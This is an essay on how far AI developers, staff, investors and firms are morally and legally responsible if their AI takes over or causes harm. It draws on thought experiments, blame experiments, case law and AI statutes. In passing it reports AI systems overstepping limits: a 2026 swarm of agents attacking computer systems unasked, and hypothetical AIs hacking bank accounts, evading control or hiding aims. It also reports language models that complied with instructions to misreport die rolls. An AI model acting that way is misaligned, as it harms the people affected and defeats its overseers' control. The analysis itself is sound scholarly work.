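Williams's other famous case is more favourable to the company. Jim, a traveller, meets a captain who is about to have twenty captives shot. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself, and the captives beg him to accept. Williams thought that Jim should probably do it. The man Jim shoots would have died anyway, so he loses almost nothing by Jim's choice, unlike the third person in the gangster's offer. If a reckless rival really is about to endanger all of us, a careful company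 could say that we are already in the captives' position.

### Lowering everyone's risk

Suppose a runaway trolley is certain to kill five people unless a bystander turns it onto a loop. The loop leads back to the same five people, but uphill, so nine times out of ten the trolley will stop before it reaches them. He turns it, and by bad luck it kills them. He sent the trolley along the track where it killed them, but it is hard to see what complaint any of them could have, because he improved the chances of each. Likewise, if a careful company's AI takes the place of one twice as dangerous, the company seems to wrong nobody, even if disaster follows. Franz can't defend himself this way, because he did nothing to improve his prisoner's chances.

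 This is the most convincing form of the defence, but it works only under several conditions.

The bystander in the trolley case faces one existing threat, but a careful company that builds its own AI may be adding a second. Suppose its AI has a 10 per cent chance of taking over and its reckless rival's has a 20 per cent chance. If the careful company keeps the rival's AI off the market, everyone's risk falls from 20 per cent to 10. But if both companies release their AIs and the two risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 per cent. The careful company then lowers the overall risk only if it has at least a 44 per cent chance of keeping the rival out. If competition makes the rival hurry and raises the risk from its AI to 25 per cent, the careful company needs at least a 56 per cent chance.

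Because the leading companies have so far released their models side by side, a careful company should probably argue that it makes its rivals safer. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. On the same figures, the company would have to reduce its rival's risk from 20 per cent to about 11 just to offset the risk it adds. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks competition instead pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety.

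The company must also have no better way to avert the danger. In January, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", though he allowed for a slight moderation. By September he was calling for companies to slow down, and thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This shows how quickly a confident view about what is inevitable can change, though it doesn't prove that rivals will agree. Anthropic has committed to giving outside evaluators continuing access, while Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

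A company's promise to stop if the others stop would still be better than nothing, because it would test whether the company is building AI for the reason it gives, that others would build it anyway. Suppose Franz says he tortures prisoners because Hans would do it otherwise. If Franz continues after Hans deserts, that was never his reason.

### Who is the developer?

An engineer inside a company can make the same excuse, that somebody else would take her job. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz considers the bombing of Dresden, where thousands of airmen took part in the raids and hardly any of them made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. Kutz argues that a person who intentionally takes part in what others are doing is accountable for the harm they cause, whether or not his own part changes the result.

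Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a matter of degree, which depends on how bad the main wrong is, how knowingly and freely the person contributes, how important the contribution is, and how far she shares the main wrongdoers' purpose. They also think complicity can be justified on balance. After the Rwandan genocide, for example, aid workers fed refugees in camps that the killers controlled. On either account, staff are complicit only if the release itself is wrong.

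The executives who order a release are the main agents, not accomplices. Bengio grants that shareholders and the profit motive constrain them. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of shares, so they could not easily blame their shareholders.

Investors have less control, but they can't plead ignorance. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor's contribution depends on how much the company needs the money. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. But it had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, so one more investor's money might still matter. Someone who buys shares from another investor gives the company nothing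 directly, although demand for its shares makes it easier to raise money later.

An engineer who helps train the model is taking part in a joint project, so on Kutz's view she can't escape responsibility by saying that her colleagues would have finished without her. On Lepora and Goodin's view, what she contributes matters. A researcher with a rare idea may be much harder to replace than she thinks, while a programmer who maintains the payroll system adds almost nothing to the danger. Few of them can say they weren't warned, especially since Coxon's resignation.

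### Should they leave?

Safety researchers are the hardest to judge, because they work to prevent the disaster but also help the company release its next model. Benton, who left Anthropic for METR, says many of them believe that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

Bengio, whose own research helped make today's AI possible, asks people who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He thinks that safety work there isn't slowing the race enough, and he rejects the argument about rivals because neither country and none of the companies is ready to build AI safely. That doesn't quite answer the argument, since one unprepared company can still be more dangerous than another. He is more persuasive about self-deception, writing that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.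 He is also recruiting for LawZero, his own non-profit laboratory, but that doesn't weaken his reasons.

Bengio accepts that there are good reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources that outsiders lack. A researcher who stays may find a dangerous flaw before release, and can then tell the public or refuse to approve the model. If someone careless replaces her, the company loses some of its protection against such flaws. She needn't share the company's haste, so Lepora and Goodin could regard her as complicit but still justified, like the aid workers. But this reasoning supports her staying only while she has some influence and is prepared to use it. If her managers ignore every warning and she says nothing outside the company, she mainly helps them look careful.

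An engineer who makes the models more powerful has a harder time defending her work. She might join the most careful company because she thinks its lead lowers the total risk, but then her defence is no stronger than the company's.

Leaving can also influence other people. Benton had planned to explain his departure at some point, and Coxon's resignation made him want to speak at once. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible. If each of them stays quiet because they expect nobody else to object, their silence gives the others a reason to stay.

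### Chalk for a doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present the objection that safety measures may postpone an AI's first serious failure until the AI is powerful enough to do far more damage. They compare this to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall. She asks for it when she is four feet up, and it will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling. If you refuse, she will break a few bones, but if you give it to her, she may fall from high enough to die.

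The argument has four premises. First, a failure will occur, where a failure means something like an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people. Second, the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be. Third, safety measures raise how powerful we should expect AI to be when it first fails. Fourth, we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse. The argument doesn't apply to locking your door, because locks don't help create more powerful burglars.

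Better safety measures might make disasters rarer, but Cappelen and colleagues argue that a longer wait for the next disaster will make it worse. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and they doubt that it can, because safety depends on fallible people and devices and has to be precise, whereas an AI can do great damage without careful aim. Even if protective and destructive abilities grow equally fast, a brief imbalance could be disastrous.

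The comparison with climbing may fail at a different point, because a climber who breaks her ankle stops climbing, while AI development may continue after an accident. Suppose that without safety work, an early accident will kill 10,000 people and have a 10 per cent chance of ending AI development. If development continues, there is a 50 per cent chance that an AI will later kill everyone. The chance of the later disaster is then 45 per cent, so safety work that prevents the accident is worthwhile if it brings that chance below 45 per cent. If the accident had a 90 per cent chance of ending development, safety work would have to bring the chance of the later disaster below 5 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues call replies like this holism, because they depend on what happens after the first failure.

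The events of 2026 give some idea of how a small accident affects AI development. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. No one was hurt, but the incident helped to persuade Amodei that companies should slow down, though he made clear that he didn't mean they should halt training.

Even if the calculation favoured an early accident, someone who withheld a safety measure to bring about that accident would be using the victims as a means, like Vredenburgh's regulator. The argument is more useful for choosing between kinds of safety work. Training that makes a model just reliable enough to sell is like giving the climber chalk, whereas a test that could show the model is too dangerous to release is more like telling the climber to come down.

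### When no AI attacks

In the drift case, almost everyone can truthfully say that somebody else would have done what they did. Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people's loss of control over one part of society weakens their control over the others. Companies that profit from AI can spend those profits on shaping the law, and culture that AI produces may teach people to accept the result. People therefore can't count on politics to correct the economy, or the other way round.

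Suppose an insurer replaces 500 clerks with AI because its competitors have done so. If it refused, it would go bankrupt and the clerks would lose their jobs anyway. The insurer has a better excuse than Franz, because torturing a prisoner would be wrong even if nobody else ever did it. An insurer that was the only one to automate its offices would not threaten anyone's control of the future.

But acts that are harmless on their own can do harm together. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of a thousand victims. Together they cause agony. Parfit concludes that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. His torturers, however, know what they are doing together and could stop without losing anything. The insurers may not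 know, and stopping might ruin them. They also don't share a project, as the airmen over Dresden did, and Kutz himself finds pollution and other harms from uncoordinated behaviour harder to explain.

Perhaps one of the steps does make the difference. If humans lose control at some unknown point in a series of 10,000 handovers, each has on average a one-in-10,000 chance of being decisive. With eight billion people affected, each handover is equivalent to taking control away from 800,000 people. This counts against an organisation that hands over a function it could easily have kept, but much less against the insurer, because if the insurer refused, a competitor would take its customers and the decisive step would come only slightly later.

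So humanity could lose control without any ordinary firm having done the harm. But the AI's developers couldn't call themselves one small contributor among thousands, because there would be few of them and they would have supplied thousands of firms with the means to replace people. If they could foresee the loss of control, they would at least have knowingly enabled it.

Even a firm that can't stop alone because of competition can support a rule that binds its competitors too. If the insurer's owner lobbies against such a rule, she can no longer say that competition left her no choice. Benton notes that AI companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would currently risk antitrust liability. A government that keeps this liability in place and offers no rule of its own is doing more than standing by, because it is threatening to punish the companies for the agreement that would let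 them stop.

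## How do ordinary people and courts judge harm done through an independent agent?

Legislators make the rules that bind AI companies, and juries may have to apply them. Both will probably rely on ordinary ideas about causing, intending and allowing. Philosophers rely on the same ideas when they ask whether Bob may push the boulder. Over the past few decades, researchers have tested how people use these ideas.

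### The chairman and the cart

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants the profit. The company goes ahead, and the environment suffers. The second story is the same except that the programme helps the environment. Most readers of the first story (82 per cent) said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but most readers of the second (77 per cent) said he did not help it intentionally.

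A second experiment, with 42 people, replaced the chairman with a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill. When his order moved soldiers into the line of fire, 77 per cent said he put them there intentionally, but when it moved them out, 70 per cent said he did not move them out intentionally. Across both experiments, people gave the agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame but 1.4 for praise.

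Under double effect, the chairman's harm is an unintended side effect, but most people evidently don't use "intentionally" that way. A jury might therefore call deaths intentional even if the developers never wanted them. But the chairman knows the harm will happen and says he doesn't care, whereas the developers in the seizure case hope it won't. Knobe's result is more relevant to a company that dismissed a warning than to one that took it seriously.

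Disapproval also seems to affect what people count as a cause. In a 1992 study by Mark Alicke, described in The Psychologist, people were more likely to blame a speeding driver for causing an accident if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present.

Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments*, report two experiments with a similar result for doing and allowing. In one story, a doctor disconnects an unconscious homeless man from a respirator, out of either pity or contempt. People were more inclined to see the doctor as ending the man's life, rather than allowing it to end, when he acted out of contempt.

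Barry and colleagues tested whether people treat enabling as a separate category in three experiments, each with 240 Americans recruited online. Each person read one of eight stories about John, Tom and a cart that injures Tom at the bottom of a hill, so thirty people judged each story. John either knew that Tom would be hurt or couldn't have known. In the second experiment, people chose between doing, enabling and allowing. In the third, a new group rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom. The table gives the results for six of the stories.

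| What John did | Doing | Enabling | Allowing | Should compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed the cart, knowing | 80% | 13% | 7% | 6.2 |
| Pushed the cart, not knowing | 33% | 53% | 13% | 4.9 |
| Removed a rock in its path, knowing | 33% | 37% | 30% | 5.9 |
| Removed a rock in its path, not knowing | 13% | 63% | 23% | 2.5 |
| Failed to block it, knowing | 3% | 20% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Failed to block it, not knowing | 3% | 17% | 80% | 2.6 |

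Barry and colleagues conclude that people think of enabling as a separate category. But the second row fits their own theory poorly. Under that theory, pushing a cart onto someone clearly counts as doing harm whatever John knows, yet most people called the innocent push enabling. Perhaps some of them wanted a gentler word for an accident.

The compensation ratings are more informative. People treated John almost like someone who pushed the cart if he knowingly removed the rock, but like a bystander if he removed it unknowingly. So a company that lifts a safeguard after a warning can expect little sympathy for arguing that it only removed an obstacle.

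### Harm at one remove

Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009), in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, found that people often judge a company less harshly when another agent does the damage. In their first experiment, 150 people read about a drug company with a barely profitable cancer drug. In one version, the company raises the price from $3 to $9 a pill. In the other, it sells the drug to a smaller company, which raises the price to $15. People who read only one version rated the direct price rise 6.9 out of 10 for unethical behaviour and the sale 5.1, although the sale hurt patients more. People who saw both versions together thought the sale was worse. The same reversal occurred in stories about toxic land and air pollution.

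People may judge the sale more leniently because the seller might not have known what the buyer would do. To test this, Paharia and colleagues gave 518 people in Kentucky stories in which the final price was always $9. People judged the direct rise more harshly (7.5) than the sale (5.9). The score was 6.4 when the story added that the seller knew about the coming rise, and 6.6 when the second company was merely carrying out a contract for the first, so some leniency remained. But when 43 other people compared all four stories side by side, they judged the sale as harshly as the direct rise if the seller had known or controlled the result, and were more lenient only when this was unclear.

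If leniency disappears once people can compare the cases, it was probably a mistake. The leniency that remains seems reasonable, and it depends on what the first agent knew and controlled. Developers can truthfully say that they don't know what their AI will do, but the presence of another agent between them and the victims does little by itself to excuse them.

People may also behave less honestly when they act through an AI. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 people to report ten private die rolls, paying them more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Among those who had a machine report for them, about 75 per cent were honest when they had to write an explicit rule for each roll, about half when they chose examples for the machine to learn from, and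 about 15 per cent when they only set a dial between accuracy and profit. A second study with 801 people gave nearly the same figures among those who chose to delegate.

People who set the dial to profit can get the money without writing down a lie. Training an AI is somewhat similar, since a company picks examples and rewards and leaves the machine to find the means. The comparison is limited because the participants could easily guess what the machine would do, while developers in the seizure case can't. But the study still gives a reason to distrust developers' own sense that they have done nothing wrong, since it is easier for people to feel innocent when they didn't have to specify the method.

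Köbis and colleagues also compared human helpers with four language models from 2023 and 2024. When people gave written instructions to cheat on every roll, three of the models complied 98 per cent of the time and the fourth 79 per cent, though an explicit ban on misreporting made them comply less. Human helpers often refused, even though refusing cost them money. A company that replaces people with AI loses the partial safeguard their consciences provided and has to supply its own.

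### Blaming the machine

Several experiments have tested how people assign blame when an AI causes harm. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, fifty people read about a user who tells an AI to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. In a second study, with about 160 people, those who read that the user had ordered the hacking gave the user 87 and the AI 47. Those who read that the AI had decided on its own to seek power and needed money for it gave the AI 73 and the user 49, almost the same as when the user had asked it to make money.

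However, people don't judge an AI exactly as they would judge a person. When the roles were reversed and an AI ordered a human to hack the accounts, people rated the AI's blame at 57, compared with 87 for a human who gave the same order.

A further study added a developer who had ignored or skipped safety tests. Participants thought the developer played a large part in causing the theft. They assigned the user a smaller part than before, but the AI's part did not shrink. So people can see an AI as a major cause of harm without assigning its developer a smaller role, much as critics of the pie model would recommend.

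Courts often require juries to divide fault into percentages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to do this as jurors in two of four cases of accidental harm, such as one in which an AI deletes a business's files. The jurors divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI. About 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

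Once the AI was excluded, some of its share of the blame went to the user or the victim, rather than all of it to the company, in 73 per cent of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI. The figure was 27 per cent on a stricter measure, which ignores increases that merely keep the other parties' shares in proportion. One juror had given the victim 10 per cent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. Without the AI, the juror raised the victim's share to 25 per cent and lowered the company's to 30.

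This can cost victims a lot of money. American courts commonly reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault. Under the strictest rule, contributory negligence, a victim who is at all at fault gets nothing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users of AI jointly liable, so that a victim could collect all the compensation they are due from either one.

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* reports that describing an AI as an agent makes people, even those with experience of AI, hold the company that created it less responsible for its mistakes. A headline such as "AI hacks hospital" may therefore lead readers to blame the developer less. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* points out that blaming an AI is also attractive because the accuser doesn't risk making an innocent person suffer.

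The findings don't all agree. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* says the evidence on whether people blame machines less than humans is mixed and depends strongly on context. In the experiments in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, people never blamed property that acts for itself more than they blamed its owner. That may be because an owner has authority over the property, while a user who only asks for money seems to have less.

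### What the experiments can settle

If most people said that developers whose AI takes over have killed everyone, that would be weak evidence that the developers had broken a constraint against killing. If Cushman and colleagues are right, some people would say it because they already disapproved of the developers. If we call the release a killing only because we think it was wrong, using that judgment to show that it was wrong would be circular.

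But people may not simply infer whether an act is a killing from whether it is wrong, or the reverse. In *Intention, temporal order, and moral judgments*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Mallon and colleagues found that the order in which an act's good and bad effects occur influences whether people call it a killing, while the agent's intention influences whether they call it wrong. They also think their results count against the claim that moral judgements determine whether people see an effect as intentional.

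In experiments by Cushman and Young (2011), the difference between acting and omitting affected people's moral judgements mainly by changing what they thought the agent had caused. The difference between a means and a side effect worked mainly by changing what they thought the agent had intended. These findings are consistent with both distinctions being morally sound. If causing a death does matter morally, we should expect moral judgements to depend on what people think someone caused.

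Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found a more worrying result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. They asked people to choose between two plans for a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the descriptions mentioned lives saved, 72 per cent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same plans were described in terms of deaths, 78 per cent preferred the gamble. Perhaps the distinction between doing and allowing is also just an effect of how the choice is described, with people seeing killing as a loss and letting die as a missed gain.

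Kamm replies with an example in which everyone stands to lose. A driver is taking five healthy people to get an antidote before poisonous snakes reach their town, and a sixth healthy person is blocking the road. It still seems wrong to run that person over, so the distinction must involve more than losses and gains. People who argue about AI should still be careful with their wording, because "delay will kill millions" and "delay will mean that we save fewer people" may describe the same policy.

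Camilla Colombo's view seems the most helpful here. She thinks the distinction is a useful rule of thumb for identifying who is especially responsible for a harm, but less reliable in cases that are unusual or short of detail. An AI takeover is both. The experiments involve stolen money, lost files and injuries, so we can't assume people would judge the deaths of billions the same way.

### When another person's choice breaks the chain

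English criminal law comes close to Hart and Honoré's view that a person's free, deliberate and informed act frees earlier actors from responsibility for what follows. In R v Kennedy, a man prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to another man, who injected himself and died. In 2007 the House of Lords, then the highest court, quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction because the dead man was an adult who had freely chosen to inject himself and knew what he was doing.

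Gemma Evans gave heroin to her sixteen-year-old half-sister, who injected herself and then showed signs of an overdose. Evans stayed with her but didn't call for help, and the girl died. In 2009 the Court of Appeal upheld Evans's conviction for manslaughter. The girl had freely chosen to take the drug, but that did not excuse Evans's failure to get help, because Evans had helped create a situation that she knew, or should have known, had become life-threatening.

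Civil courts, which decide on compensation, accept the defence less often. In Stansbie v Troman, an English case from 1948, a decorator went out for wallpaper and left a client's front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole her jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the decorator had to pay because the reason to lock the door was to prevent theft. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, gives the general principle: if my conduct is negligent because someone else might act in a certain way, I remain liable when they do, even if their act is a crime.

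In Weirum v. RKO General (1975), the California Supreme Court held a radio station liable for a death caused by its listeners' driving. The station had offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, and its driver died. The station argued that the teenagers had chosen to drive recklessly, but the court found that reckless driving was the foreseeable danger of such a contest.

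Under these cases, developers gain little by proving that their AI is a free agent. If releasing the AI is negligent because it might take control, a takeover is the risk that made the release negligent.

Employers are liable for their employees' wrongs even if they were not careless themselves. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case, Spencer v. Johnson, in which a jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer, and the court added the two together. If courts treated AI like an employee, they would add its share of the fault to the company's. But this rule normally covers only what employees do in the course of their work, and a company could argue that seizing power was not part of the AI's job.

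In criminal law, a closer comparison may be a case where the harm passes through someone who can't be guilty. In R v Michael, decided in 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse poison and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where her five-year-old son found it and gave it to the baby. The mother was still guilty of murder. She hadn't planned the child's act, but it didn't break the chain of causation because he couldn't be guilty himself. An AI without moral understanding would presumably be in the child's position, although its developers wouldn't share the mother's purpose.

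### Dangerous animals and a burning mattress

Courts have long dealt with harm done by animals, which act on their own but can't be guilty. Traditionally, the keeper of a wild animal is liable for the harm it does however carefully he kept it, while the keeper of a dog is liable without fault only if he knew the dog was dangerous. In Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus, an English case from 1957, a small dog frightened a trained circus elephant, which knocked down a booth with people in it. The judge accepted that this elephant was as tame as a cow, but held the circus liable because elephants as a species are dangerous. If courts put powerful AI in the same category, a model's good behaviour so far would not protect its developer.

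A keeper can also be guilty of murder. In January 2001 Marjorie Knoller took a very large, unmuzzled dog called Bane into the hallway of her San Francisco apartment building. Bane attacked and killed her neighbour, Diane Whipple. A vet had warned Knoller and her husband about their two dogs, and witnesses described about thirty earlier incidents in which the dogs had threatened people or got out of control. A jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder.

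The appeal in People v. Knoller concerned what Knoller had to know to be guilty of murder. The trial judge thought murder required awareness of a high probability of death and ordered a new trial. The Court of Appeal thought awareness of a risk of serious injury was enough. In 2007 the California Supreme Court rejected both standards and held that she had to know her conduct endangered human life and act in conscious disregard of that danger. The case went back to the trial court, which reinstated the murder conviction in 2008.

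Nobody suggested that Knoller was excused because the dog Bane, rather than she, carried out the attack. Her guilt depended on her own state of mind, but she could be guilty without wanting the death or thinking it likely. Developers who have publicly estimated a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone would find it hard to deny that they knew of a danger to life. They could more plausibly deny that they disregarded it if they had tested the model thoroughly and acted on the results. Knoller also had thirty warnings about Bane in particular, whereas a company may have only general warnings about AI.

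In R v Miller (1983), the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of a man who accidentally started a fire and then did nothing about it. James Miller, who was squatting in a house in Birmingham, fell asleep holding a lit cigarette. He woke to find his mattress smouldering, moved to another room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. The court held that once he realised he had created the danger, he had to do what he reasonably could about it, even if that only meant calling the fire brigade.

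The managers who see their AI collecting passwords and leave it running are in Miller's position, and having released it innocently would not excuse them. The law here matches the common judgement about the woman who poisoned the teapot.

### Intention, virtual certainty and recklessness

In English law, murder requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury. People intend what they are trying to bring about, however unlikely success is, so a replacement developer who wants people dead has the required intention.

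The law can also treat a death as intended when the defendant didn't want it. In R v Woollin (1998), a man lost his temper and threw his baby son, who hit a hard surface and died. The House of Lords ruled that a jury may find intention in such cases only if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant realised it. The trial judge had used the broader test of a substantial risk, so the Lords replaced the murder conviction with manslaughter. Under the Lords' test, someone who blows up an aeroplane to claim insurance on the cargo can be convicted of murder even if the passengers' deaths were a side effect. This is stricter than double effect, since it lets a jury treat a virtually certain side effect as intended.

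A developer who thinks there is a 10 or even 25 per cent chance of a takeover is far from virtually certain of one, so the relevant category is recklessness. Under English law, people are normally reckless if they knowingly take a risk that is unreasonable in the circumstances known to them. The American Model Penal Code similarly defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". A surgeon who knows that a patient may die isn't reckless if the operation is worth the danger. A court therefore has to judge whether the reason for taking the risk was good enough, as the doctrine of double effect also requires.

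The same conduct may be murder in one place and manslaughter in another. Under the Model Penal Code, a reckless killing is murder if the recklessness shows extreme indifference to human life, and California reached a similar result in Knoller's case. In England, a developer who took a terrible risk without wanting anyone to die or being virtually certain that someone would could be guilty of manslaughter but not of murder.

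People who don't know of a risk may still be negligent, but criminal law limits how far their ignorance can count against them. In 2017 the English Court of Appeal quashed the manslaughter conviction of Honey Rose, an optometrist who had failed to properly examine the back of a boy's eyes. A proper examination would have revealed the condition that killed him five months later. The court held that the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have known if she had examined him properly.

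This decision seems to help a company that skips its safety tests, and it conflicts with the experiment in which people judged a developer about equally for skipping tests and for ignoring their results. But it wouldn't protect a company that already had serious evidence of danger. Rose had no sign that this boy's life was at risk, whereas a company that cancels a test because it fears the result does have a sign of danger.

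### The wording of AI statutes

Murder and manslaughter trials take place after people have died, and there might be no courts after a successful takeover. Recent AI laws therefore impose duties before a catastrophe occurs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and requires developers to report serious incidents to the state. It doesn't specify who must compensate victims if a catastrophe occurs.

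Its definition of catastrophic risk gives the developer and the model separate roles. The risk is that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will "materially contribute" to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several things in that incident, such as helping someone make a weapon capable of mass killing, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder if a human did it.

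Under this wording, a developer can contribute to deaths even when the model does something that would be murder if a human did it. "Materially contribute" is weaker than "cause" in its everyday sense, since a contribution can be material without being the main cause. The statute also uses "causing", but the subject of that verb is a loss of control over the model, not the developer. Applying the statute therefore doesn't require deciding whether the developer killed anyone.

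New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature originally passed it in June 2025, defined critical harm as harm "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's use, storage or release of a model. "Enabled" plainly covers a company that gives someone else the means to do harm, so legislators didn't need to settle whether enabling is a form of doing.

That version also had a clause on intervening actors. Harm inflicted by a human counted as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The clause mentioned only an "intervening human actor", so it offered no such protection when the AI itself did the harm. On this point, the bill treated an AI more like Knoller's dog than like the man who injected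 himself with heroin.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so the June wording is a better guide to how legislators first approached the problem than to what New York now requires.

Another California law, AB 316, deals most directly with the defence that the AI made its own decision. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't defend a civil claim by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

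### Products that go on learning

The European Union's new product liability directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Victims must show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume either or both, provided the victim shows that they are likely.

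When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. This almost directly answers Matthias, who thought that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine picks up later. A third party's role in causing the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability either, so a company couldn't pay its victims less on the grounds that a hacker exploited the defect.

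Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of science at the time. An AI developer might use this defence if the defect was an aim hidden in a neural network. Victims could answer that the company knew such aims were possible and that no reliable test for them existed, which arguably makes the product less safe than people are entitled to expect. Countries can also withhold the defence. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so someone who gives a model away as a hobby may avoid it.

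Nguyen and colleagues recall one of the original reasons for liability without fault, which Justice Roger Traynor gave in a 1944 California case about an exploding bottle. A manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. That works for bottles and may work for an AI that deletes files or gives bad medical advice. But no insurer could pay for the deaths of most of humanity, and no company would be left to collect from, so the threat of having to pay compensation gives developers much less reason to prevent a takeover than to prevent ordinary accidents.
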